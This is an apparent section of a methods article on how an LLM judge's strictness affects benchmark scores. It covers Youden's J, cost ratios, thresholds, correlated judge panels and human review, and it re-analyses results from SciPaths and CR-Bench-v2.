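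For a claim that a capability exists, a strict judge's score is usually a cautious estimate, but it can be too high when the tested model is very weak. Suppose only 10 of a model's 10,000 pairs are true matches. The strict judge in the invented benchmark, with its false-acceptance rate of 0.2%, would accept about 6 of them and about 21 of the other pairs. The model's score would be 27 matches, nearly three times the true number.

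The last two rows of the table both involve filtering data, but they need different judges. A strict judge is better when researchers keep the accepted pairs, because false acceptances put errors into the dataset, while missed matches only make it smaller. If they delete the accepted items instead, a missed match leaves a copy of a test question in the training data and a false acceptance only removes a harmless item, so a permissive judge is better.

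### The case for Youden's J

Rankings depend on differences between models, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that Youden's J is the right measure for choosing a judge for this purpose. Their argument takes two lines of algebra. If a share *x* of a model's outputs are true matches, the judge accepts a share

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

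When a model's true accuracy *x* rises, its measured accuracy *y* rises by J times as much, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The permissive judge in the invented benchmark has a J of 0.85, so it shrinks a true gap of 2 points between two models to 1.7 points. The strict judge, with a J of 0.56, shrinks it to 1.1 points.

Collot and colleagues recommend reporting J as *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, but it uses the familiar scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the SciPaths sample, Flash has a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and Pro has 0.79.

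They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges for ranking five models. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew each judge's sensitivity and false-acceptance rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing, and varied the share of positives from 1% to 50%. Balanced accuracy may help less under narrower conditions, such as comparing two competent judges on a benchmark where 5% of pairs match.

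Suppose two models in the invented benchmark have true match rates of 4% and 6%, with 10,000 pairs each. The permissive judge shows a wider gap between them, but it also accepts more pairs overall, which makes its scores noisier. If pairs are independent, the gap is 4.7 standard errors under the permissive judge and 4.6 under the strict one. The two judges therefore detect the difference about equally well, even though the permissive judge has a much higher J.

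The algebra also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's outputs, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. It describes the share of pairs the judge accepts. SciPaths instead applies one-to-one matching and then computes F1, so J is only an approximate guide there.

### What J assumes about costs

J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this implies how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. In the invented benchmark, one more missed match lowers sensitivity by 1/500 and one more false acceptance lowers specificity by 1/9,500, so J treats a missed match as 19 times as bad as a false acceptance. It treats the two as equally bad only when half of all pairs are matches.

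When matches are rare, this weighting allows many false acceptances for each extra match found. The permissive judge finds 160 more matches than the strict one, so it would score at least as high on J with up to 3,040 extra false acceptances. At that limit its precision would be about 0.13, which few benchmark builders would accept.

An example from Collot and colleagues illustrates the same point. Two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 with 133 false alarms, and Judge B finds 47 with 69 false alarms. B has higher F1 and accuracy, but A has higher J, and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. But A raises 64 more false alarms than B to find 16 more violations, or four false alarms per extra violation. A is better only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible for a safety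 team, but much less so for someone running a benchmark who wants to avoid inflated scores.

Smits advises researchers to state the cost ratio they actually have in mind. A generalised version of the index, given in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker*, does this by multiplying specificity by

*R* = (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a missed match) × (non-matches / matches)

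before adding it to sensitivity. If both mistakes are equally costly, *R* is 19 in the invented benchmark, and the strict judge wins. If a false acceptance costs half as much as a missed match, *R* is 9.5 and the permissive judge wins.

Researchers can choose between two judges by looking only at the pairs on which they disagree. The permissive judge accepts 400 pairs that the strict one rejects, of which 160 are matches and 240 are not. The permissive judge is the better choice if a missed match is more than 240/160 = 1.5 times as bad as a false acceptance. Researchers can usually say whether it is more or less than 1.5 times as bad, even if they can't give an exact ratio.

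No formula gives the ratio. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* notes that, for medical tests, which error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one. For a benchmark, the decision depends on how the scores will be used, and the builders should write it down before they compare judges.

### Changing the model or the prompt

If neither judge suits the purpose, researchers can change how strict a judge is. The simplest way is to replace the model, but that changes more than strictness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive MiniMax releases as judges. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

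The part of their data most like matching answers to a reference is a set of 200 technical answers graded as wrong, partly right or right. On these answers, the largest Qwen3 model agreed with the human labels 53% of the time and the smallest 60%, with overlapping intervals. A newer or bigger judge therefore needs its own check against human labels.

Rewriting the prompt instead of changing the model can have surprising effects. Pereira and colleagues wrote "balanced", "strict" and "lenient" prompts for the judges in CR-Bench-v2, their code review benchmark. The table shows the share of 174 known bugs that each judge counted as found by the same set of comments, which GPT-5.2 had written in a single pass.

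| Judge | Balanced | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.3% | 21.8% | 26.4% |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the lenient prompt credited the fewest bugs. Only Claude's results follow the order the prompts' names suggest, and its three counts differ by just one or two bugs.

The wording of the prompts probably explains this. The balanced prompt counts a comment as a hit if it "identifies or relates to" the same issue, so a comment on a similar topic can count. The lenient prompt asks the judge to be generous, but also tells it to work out which issue the comment describes and then decide whether that issue matches the bug. This extra step may matter more than the request for generosity.

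The prompts had an even larger effect on how the judges sorted the remaining comments into valid suggestions and noise. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of the comments useful under the balanced prompt and 35% under the lenient one. The balanced prompt includes an instruction, missing from the lenient one, to avoid the noise label unless a comment is really unhelpful.

Pereira and colleagues also scored comments from a version of GPT-5.2 that revises its own reviews. This version found more bugs than the single-pass version under all nine combinations of judge and prompt, but its lead ranged from about 3 points to almost 9.

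Before using a new prompt, researchers can measure how strict it is by running it on pairs of answers and references that people have already labelled, then counting how many of the matches and how many of the non-matches it accepts.

### Moving a threshold

Some judges give each pair a score, such as the probability that it is a match. Researchers can choose a cut-off and accept every pair above it, which controls strictness more finely than a prompt does. In this invented example, one judge scores the 10,000 pairs, 500 of which are matches.

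| Cut-off | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Precision | Youden's J | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 280 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 440 | 260 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 320 |
| 0.3 | 470 | 700 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 730 |
| 0.1 | 490 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 2,010 |

Collot and colleagues recommend the cut-off with the highest J. Here that cut-off is 0.3, and most of the pairs accepted at it are false. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cut-off is 0.7, where the judge makes the fewest mistakes in total.

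The difference follows from Smits's cost ratio. Lowering the cut-off raises both sensitivity and the false-acceptance rate, and J increases as long as sensitivity rises faster. With equal costs and a base rate of 5%, sensitivity has to rise more than 19 times as fast to reduce the total cost. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 8 points of sensitivity and 1.7 points of false acceptances, a ratio of about 5, so it improves J but increases the total cost.

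Researchers should keep the labels they used to choose a prompt or a cut-off out of the final check.

### Adding votes

With a panel of judges, strictness depends on how many judges must accept a pair. Requiring all of them is strict, requiring only one is permissive, and requiring a majority is in between. Because language models often make the same mistakes, a panel may improve on its members' accuracy less than many researchers expect. They expect the improvement because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

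Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task fairly close to matching. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges join, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

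Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the mistakes of more capable judges were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses about 92% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Yang and colleagues gained the least from asking one model repeatedly.

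| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model asked five times | 5 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

In Yang and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of a set of deliberately misleading comparisons when asked once, and on 48.2% when the majority of five answers counted. Because its accuracy on a single answer was below 50%, five independent votes would have lowered it to about 43%. The prediction errors across all the repeated-vote panels are better evidence that the votes were correlated. On these comparisons, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points, while predictions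 that allowed for correlation were off by 0.8.

A panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones and got 3.8 effective votes, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better. Kohli's panel of nine beat its best member by only 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, outperformed all of its judges. Researchers therefore have to test a panel against human labels, as they would any other judge, and compare it with the best single judge.

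### Judges that accept almost everything

A majority vote can't make up for a bias that most of the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*.

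Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly these rates would be right about 91% of the time even though its J would be only 0.21.

A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A stricter rule, under which four votes were enough to reject an item, raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If one vote were enough, the judges would accept only about 58% of the valid feedback and still let through roughly a quarter of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues chose four using their human labels, so another task would need its own labels to set the number.

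These figures don't apply directly to a matching judge, which has an expert answer to compare with. The judges in this study had no such answer, and many different comments could be valid, so they had to find each fault themselves. They saw the exercise, the student's program, some test results and a corrected program from the same model that wrote the feedback.

The balance of cases is also reversed, since most feedback was valid while most pairs in a matching benchmark are non-matches. A matching judge that rejected only 25% of non-matches would accept more than 7,000 false matches in the invented benchmark, which its builders would notice at once. On the SciPaths sample, Pro errs mainly by being too strict, wrongly rejecting 39% of matches (sensitivity 0.61) and wrongly accepting 4% of non-matches (specificity 0.96).

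The comparison is most useful for near misses. A dataset of flooded roads could sensibly need "road data", so a judge would accept that answer if it drifted from checking whether answers say the same thing as the reference to checking whether they are reasonable. Researchers can look for this drift by computing specificity on the partial matches alone.

### Sending disagreements to people

Researchers can also use both judges, accepting the pairs that both accept, rejecting the pairs that both reject and having people decide the rest. In the invented benchmark, the judges disagree on 400 of the 10,000 pairs. If people decide these correctly, they accept the 160 that match and reject the other 240.

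| Method | Pairs accepted | True matches among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 300 | 280 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Permissive judge | 700 | 440 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Both judges, with human review of disagreements | 460 | 440 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Reviewing 4% of the pairs gives the same recall as the permissive judge and slightly better precision than the strict judge. The reported number of matches, 460, is also much closer to the true 500 than either judge's count.

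Disputed pairs are hard for people too. If reviewers get 10% of the 400 wrong, precision falls to 0.91 and recall to 0.85, which is still a large improvement on either judge. But reviewers have to repeat the work for each new model, so this method is more practical for a benchmark that tests ten models than for one that tests a thousand.

People never see the mistakes that both judges make. In the invented benchmark, these are the 20 false matches that both accept and the 60 true matches that both reject, if the largest stratum contains no matches. Such shared mistakes are more common when the judges' errors are correlated than when they are independent. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on nearly every such item.

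The choice of the second judge therefore matters. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which is a reason not to pair two Gemini models. Among leading models, however, Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations for pairs of Gemini judges (0.40) and judges from different companies (0.42). The correlation fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open one. A weaker second judge would expose more of the first judge's mistakes, but it would also dispute many of the first judge's correct decisions, and people would have to read all the disputed answers.

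If there is money for more labels, reviewing the 400 disputed pairs would correct the most errors per pair read in the invented example, finding one match that the strict judge missed for every 2.5 pairs. Checking the 300 pairs that both judges accept would catch one false match for every 15 pairs. Reading the 900 pairs that both reject but at least one calls partial would find one match for every 15 pairs, and only this step could raise recall above 0.88.

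## How the judge's strictness changes the benchmark's results

Most benchmarks publish scores from one judge, so readers can't see which results would change under a stricter or more permissive one. The judge's error rates give part of the answer. The formula behind the case for Youden's J links the share of a model's pairs that are true matches (its true rate) to the share that the judge accepts (its observed rate). Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

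observed rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity)

where J is Youden's J. The last term is a floor, the score of a model with no true matches at all.

If the judge has the same error rates on all models, the gap between two models' expected scores is multiplied by J, as before, and the better model keeps the higher expected score as long as J is above zero. The floor cancels out of the gap between the scores but not out of their ratio. The table applies the strict and permissive judges from the invented benchmark of 10,000 pairs to two invented models.

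| | Model A | Model B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match rate | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 points | 3.0 |
| Observed by the strict judge | 3.6% | 1.3% | 2.2 points | 2.7 |
| Observed by the permissive judge | 7.9% | 4.4% | 3.4 points | 1.8 |

The permissive judge preserves more of the difference between the numbers of matches A and B find, while the strict judge preserves more of their ratio, so a claim that A finds "1.8 times as many" matches as B depends partly on which judge is used.

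The same judge can also score one model too high and another too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw scores are too high when the true rate of correct answers is below a turning point, and too low when it is above. The turning point is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). In their example, a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones has a turning point of 75%. The turning point is 19% for the invented permissive judge and 0.5% for the invented strict one, so at a true rate of 5% the permissive judge's score is too high and the strict judge's is too low. If later models reached a true rate of 25%, even the permissive judge would score them slightly too low, at 24%.

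### When error rates differ between models

All of this assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers. If it doesn't, the order can reverse, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True match rate | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Correct acceptances | 0.190 | 0.171 |
| False acceptances | 0.024 | 0.066 |
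| Observed rate | 0.214 | 0.237 |

Model B is worse but scores higher, which may be because it writes broader answers that the judge more often mistakes for matches. A smaller difference in specificity could also put B ahead, since B scores higher once the judge's specificity on its answers falls below about 0.948. A human check that pooled both models' pairs would find a specificity of about 0.945 and would not show that the judge is less specific on B's answers.

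A ranking is more sensitive to differences in the judge's false-acceptance rate between models when there are fewer true matches. When nearly all pairs are non-matches, one extra percentage point of false acceptances raises a model's score about as much as one extra point of true matches. A model with a true match rate of 4% would outrank one with 5% if the judge's false-acceptance rate were a little over one point higher for the weaker model.

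Real judges can vary by much more than that. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured two judges on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
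| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences between the two columns could be due to chance. In biology they are too large to be chance, and both judges' raw scores put the weaker model ahead. The judges' specificity was especially low on Gemma 3's biology answers. Bias toward a judge's own model family doesn't explain this, because Mistral Large showed the same pattern as Gemma 4. These J values are far below those of a good matching judge, so the effect probably wouldn't be the same size with such a judge. But the results show that a judge's error rates on one model may be a poor guide to its error rates on another.

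The same thing happens when judges choose the better of two responses. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 90% confidence intervals computed from GPT-5.2's raw verdicts nearly always contained the true win rate in a comparison involving Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never in one involving Qwen3-235B.

### Longer lists collect more false matches

In benchmarks that score sets of predictions, models also differ in how many predictions they make. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 3% of non-matching pairs, and a model has missed a reference item. If the model makes five predictions, the chance that the judge wrongly matches at least one of them to that item is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. A model can therefore raise its recall under a permissive judge by making more predictions, even if the extra ones are all wrong.

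The next table shows this for two invented models that each actually find 20% of the reference items, with four reference items per target. As before, the strict judge has a sensitivity of 0.56 and the permissive judge 0.88. They wrongly accept 0.2% and 3% of non-matching pairs, respectively.

| | Recall, 5 predictions | Recall, 10 predictions | F1, 5 predictions | F1, 10 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
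| True value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Strict judge | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Permissive judge | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Under the permissive judge, the model with the longer list appears to find a third more of the reference items than the other model, although both find the same number. F1 partly corrects for this because it penalises long lists. The shorter list still scores higher on F1, but its lead falls from 56% to about 16%.

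The 14% and 26% figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, and they don't account for the one-to-one limit. False acceptances probably cluster. A vague reference item may be wrongly matched with several predictions, and a broad prediction may be wrongly matched with several reference items, of which one-to-one matching keeps only one. Both effects reduce the number of reference items that receive false credit, so the figures are probably too high for a judge with a 3% error rate.

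Without a one-to-one limit, all of a broad prediction's false matches count. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which tests whether models can write grading criteria, counts a reference criterion as found if any of the model's criteria matches it. A program first picks the six model criteria closest in meaning to each reference criterion, and the judge compares only those. This limits each reference criterion to six chances of a false match, but a longer list still has an advantage because its six closest criteria will tend to be closer in meaning and so easier to mistake for matches. The study had no human check of the judge, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

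### SciPaths under both judges

Chamoun and colleagues published SciPaths results from both of their judges, the strict Gemini 3.1 Pro and the permissive Gemini Flash, so comparing the two sets can help show the effects of strictness. The table lists the ten models that appear in both sets, and the number of predictions per target comes from the strict judge's results.

| Model | Predictions per target | Recall, strict | Recall, permissive | F1, strict | F1, permissive |
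|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.18 | 0.246 | 0.432 | 0.189 | 0.331 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.95 | 0.243 | 0.388 | 0.168 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.96 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 0.152 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.00 | 0.156 | 0.351 | 0.111 | 0.260 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.49 | 0.161 | 0.409 | 0.088 | 0.226 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.39 | 0.069 | 0.250 | 0.061 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.43 | 0.070 | 0.186 | 0.060 | 0.156 |
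| GPT-4o | 6.36 | 0.085 | 0.249 | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.12 | 0.049 | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.18 | 0.045 | 0.160 | 0.029 | 0.108 |

Every score rises under the permissive judge, but the order by F1 changes in only two places. GPT-5.4 overtakes Gemini Flash for second place, and GPT-4o overtakes Qwen3-4B for seventh. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.98. The order by recall is less stable, and GPT-5.4 replaces Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place.

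The leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is ahead of GPT-5.4 on F1 by 0.037 under the strict judge but by only 0.001 under the permissive one. Even that 0.001 is in doubt, because the paper's main text gives the permissive scores as 0.335 for GPT-5.4 and 0.330 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would put GPT-5.4 first.

The judge's strictness changes the ratios between models' scores far more than the differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 is 3.1 times Gemma-4's under the strict judge and 1.5 times under the permissive one, but the difference between them falls only from 0.128 to 0.117. The ratio shrinks because the permissive judge raises the floor, which adds a similar amount to both scores.

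The floor can't be exactly the same for every model. If both judges erred equally on all models, two models with the same strict score and list length would score about the same under the permissive judge. Gemma-4 and Qwen3-4B have almost the same strict score and each make 4.4 predictions per target, but the permissive judge gives Gemma-4 0.214 and Qwen3-4B 0.156. The test set has about 700 reference items, so the gap in recall is roughly 45 matches. Chance could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Gemma-4 may write more near misses, which only the permissive judge accepts, or the strict judge may miss more of Gemma-4's true matches.

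#### Does listing more help?

GPT-5 Mini makes the most predictions, but its recall under the strict judge is only 0.161. Chamoun and colleagues conclude that models can't solve the task by trying many plausible prerequisites. Under the permissive judge, however, GPT-5 Mini's recall is 0.409, the third highest of the ten models and above Gemini Flash's.

Much of this rise in GPT-5 Mini's recall comes from the length of its lists. When the judge changes, the share of its pairs that earn credit, again estimated as recall divided by the number of predictions, rises 2.9 points, from 1.7% to 4.6%. This is similar to the increases for the other nine models, which range from 1.8 to 4.1 points. But GPT-5 Mini has about nine predictions to compare with each reference item, so the increase per pair adds much more to its recall than it would if its lists were shorter.

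It may not deserve the extra credit. If Flash wrongly accepts 3% of non-matching pairs, nearly a quarter of the reference items that GPT-5 Mini didn't find would gain a false match, which could account for most of the rise. If Flash's extra acceptances are mostly true matches that Pro missed, then listing more does help. The published scores fit both explanations, which makes the paper's conclusion less certain but doesn't refute it. GPT-5 Mini also differs from the other models in many ways besides the length of its lists. A better test would ask one model for five predictions and then for ten, and have people check the additional matches.

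#### What survives the change of judge

Two of the paper's conclusions hold under both judges. The first is that frontier models outperform open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The five best closed models score above every open-weight model, although GPT-5 Mini leads Gemma-4 by only 0.012 under the permissive judge. GPT-4o is an exception, scoring below Gemma-4 under both judges. The open-weight models tested are all small, so the results don't show how well larger ones would do.

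Every model is also far from recovering the experts' lists. Even under the permissive judge, none has a recall above 0.476. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the benchmark's "silver" lists with access to the target paper, which the tested models don't have. On the development set, these lists reach an F1 of about 0.60 under the strict judge and 0.685 under a more permissive one. The best forecast trails them by about 0.41 and 0.35, respectively. The silver score rises by only about 14% under the more permissive judge, compared with 75% for the best forecast. A list that already contains most of the reference items leaves few that could be falsely matched.

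The number of predictions per target differs between the two sets of results, from 9.49 to 8.82 for GPT-5 Mini and from 5.95 to 5.65 for Gemini Flash, so the judges didn't score identical outputs. The second run may have used new answers, or some answers may be missing from one of the runs. These differences are too small to explain why scores doubled, but they could easily change a ranking that depends on a gap of 0.001.

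The second caution is that both judges are also among the models being tested, and the paper doesn't report their error rates for each tested model. Flash doesn't seem to favour its own answers, because the two Gemini models' scores rise least in relative terms when it replaces Pro as judge. This is partly because they start with the highest scores. But GPT-5.4 starts just behind them and its F1 more than doubles, while Gemini Flash's rises by only 69%. Perhaps GPT-5.4 writes more near misses, or Pro is too strict with GPT-5.4 or too lenient with Gemini models. Comparing the two judges can't settle this because they come from the same family. Human labels for each model's pairs could, and a judge from another company would at least help.

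### Three judges on the same code reviews

CR-Bench-v2 avoids the first of these problems because Pereira and colleagues had three judges score the same review comments. The table gives the share of the 174 known bugs found by the two strongest systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, both of which revised their own reviews (self-reflection).

| Judge | GPT-5.2 with self-reflection | GPT-5-mini with self-reflection |
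|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2% (25.8 to 39.1) | 28.2% (21.8 to 35.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5% (27.6 to 42.0) | 37.4% (29.9 to 44.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.2% (25.9 to 39.1) | 35.6% (28.2 to 43.1) |

GPT-5.2 ranks first when Claude is the judge, and GPT-5-mini ranks first with the other two judges. The gaps are only five to seven bugs, and the 95% intervals in brackets overlap for every judge. Averaged over the judges, the two systems find 33.0% and 33.7% of the bugs. It is reasonable to conclude that this benchmark can't separate them, although a paper that used only one judge would have reported a winner.

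GPT-OSS 20B without self-reflection ranks last under two judges, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist ranks last under DeepSeek. The larger gaps do not reverse. Both GPT-5 models beat both open-weight models under every judge when all four use the same method. Without self-reflection, GPT-5.2 finds 3.2 to 4.9 times as many bugs as GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the judge, a difference of 20 to 25 percentage points.

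The judges disagree even more about which comments are useful. For GPT-5-mini without self-reflection, the share of useful comments is 96% according to GPT-5.4, 75% according to Claude and 37% according to DeepSeek. The choice of judge also changes the gap between systems. GPT-5.2's share of useful comments is less than 4 points higher than GPT-5-mini's when GPT-5.4 is the judge, but 41 points higher when DeepSeek is. GPT-5.4 rates nearly every comment useful, which leaves almost no room for systems to differ.

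With self-reflection, all four models found more bugs under all three judges. The gains range from 2.9 to 12.6 points, and 8 of the 12 are statistically significant. These results support Pereira and colleagues' conclusion that comparisons made with the same judge are more reliable than absolute scores.

But three judges can agree because they share a bias. The self-reflection prompt tells the model to look for bugs it missed and to keep an issue when in doubt, so the revised reviews are probably longer. A bug counts as found if any comment matches it, and the score has no penalty for extra comments. GPT-5.2 wrote about nine comments per review with self-reflection. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of comments as matches for a missed bug, about 9% of the missed bugs would count as found. Part of the gain could come from such false matches, whichever judge did the scoring. They are less likely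 to explain all of it, because most of Claude's mistakes in the human check were correct matches that it rejected.

### A stricter judge can leave a contrast unchanged

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied whether a language model finds more errors in a text when it can also see the text's source. The model wrote complaints about the text with or without the source, and a judge decided whether each complaint identified an error that human annotators had already marked. To check the judge, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat 300 of the judge's decisions for each condition on two datasets, FRANK (news summaries) and RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved passages).

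| Dataset | Matching judge | Credited without the source | Credited with the source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | original | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| FRANK | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 72% | −3 points |
| RAGTruth | original | 67% | 91% | +24 points |
| RAGTruth | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 91% | +26 points |

On FRANK, Haiku was stricter than the other judge by 21 points in one condition and 19 in the other, so the contrast between the conditions changed by only 2 points. This disagreement would undermine a paper that reported the 96% as an absolute level, but not one that reported only the contrast. On RAGTruth, the two judges nearly agreed on the levels as well as the contrast.

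On RAGTruth, a simpler scoring rule eliminated the 26-point advantage of seeing the source. The matching judge credits the model with finding 65% of the full set of 562 marked errors without the source and 91% with it. The simpler rule gives credit whenever a complaint quotes text that overlaps with a marked error, which raises the figures to 95% and 92%. Without the source, the model quotes so much text as suspicious that its quotations often overlap with a real error even when the complaint is about something else. The simpler rule therefore greatly overstates how many errors the model finds without the source, but is about right with it. In contrast, Haiku's strictness on FRANK did little harm because it affected both conditions about equally.

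*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tests for one kind of false acceptance by pairing each review with a marked error from a different text, so that any match would have to be a mistake. The original judge accepted 0 of 298 pairs on FRANK and 3 of 300 on RAGTruth. A benchmark like SciPaths could run this test separately for each model, with almost no human labels, by pairing the model's predictions with reference items from other targets. This would show whether the judge accepts unrelated answers more often from some models than from others, but it wouldn't reveal much about near misses, which rarely occur between unrelated targets.

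Replacing a string rule with a judge can change a ranking more than replacing one judge with another. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) used both a string rule and a judge to score the same answers from twelve models to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.27, not significantly different from zero. The top model changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash under string matching to Gemini 2.5 Pro under the judge.

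Pall also tried a third rule that accepts an answer if either string matching or the judge does, which makes it more permissive than either method alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from last place under string matching to a tie for first, because the judge accepted 94% of the answers that string matching had rejected. All twelve models scored within 4 points of each other under this rule, so small differences decided the order. After accounting for question type and model, Pall found that answer length did not predict which rejected answers the judge would accept, so string matching's tendency to reject longer answers does not seem to explain the changes.

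### Which claims depend on the judge

The choice of judge matters less when most pairs are clear. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three judges decided whether a review had found an error that the researchers had planted in a paper, and their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. When judges had to decide whether other criticisms were valid, with no list to check against, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judge designs classified responses with an average accuracy of 96.5%, but two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. A matching benchmark always has a reference, but if it also has many near misses, one judge's high overall accuracy is a poor guide to how another judge would score the benchmark.

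Absolute scores are the least reliable results, because any uncorrected judging error changes them. A claim such as "the best model recovers 25% of the experts' items" should therefore name the judge. Ratios between models' scores are almost as unreliable when scores are low, because even a small shift in both scores is large compared with the weaker model's score. Differences between scores are more reliable, provided the judge errs about equally on both models.

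Researchers can test a ranking by calculating how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between models to produce the observed gap. The human check found that the strict SciPaths judge accepts 61% of true matches. If that figure holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, and all of the judge's acceptances are correct, the judge would have to accept only 49% of GPT-5.4's true matches for the two models to be truly tied on F1. A difference of that size is quite possible, and 60 labelled pairs are too few to rule it out, so the judge's errors could explain Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4. For Gemma-4 and Llama-3.1-8B to be tied with Gemini, the judge would have to accept only 20% and 9% of their true matches, respectively. Differences that large are much harder to believe, so Gemini's lead over these small models is fairly reliable.

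Comparing different styles of output requires extra care, even when the same model produced both. Chamoun and colleagues tested several ways of prompting the models but report those results only for the strict judge. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 from 0.189 to 0.221. Its recall fell slightly while its precision rose from 0.162 to 0.226, which implies that its lists became about a third shorter. A permissive judge gives longer lists more false credit, so it might show a smaller benefit from the examples, or none.

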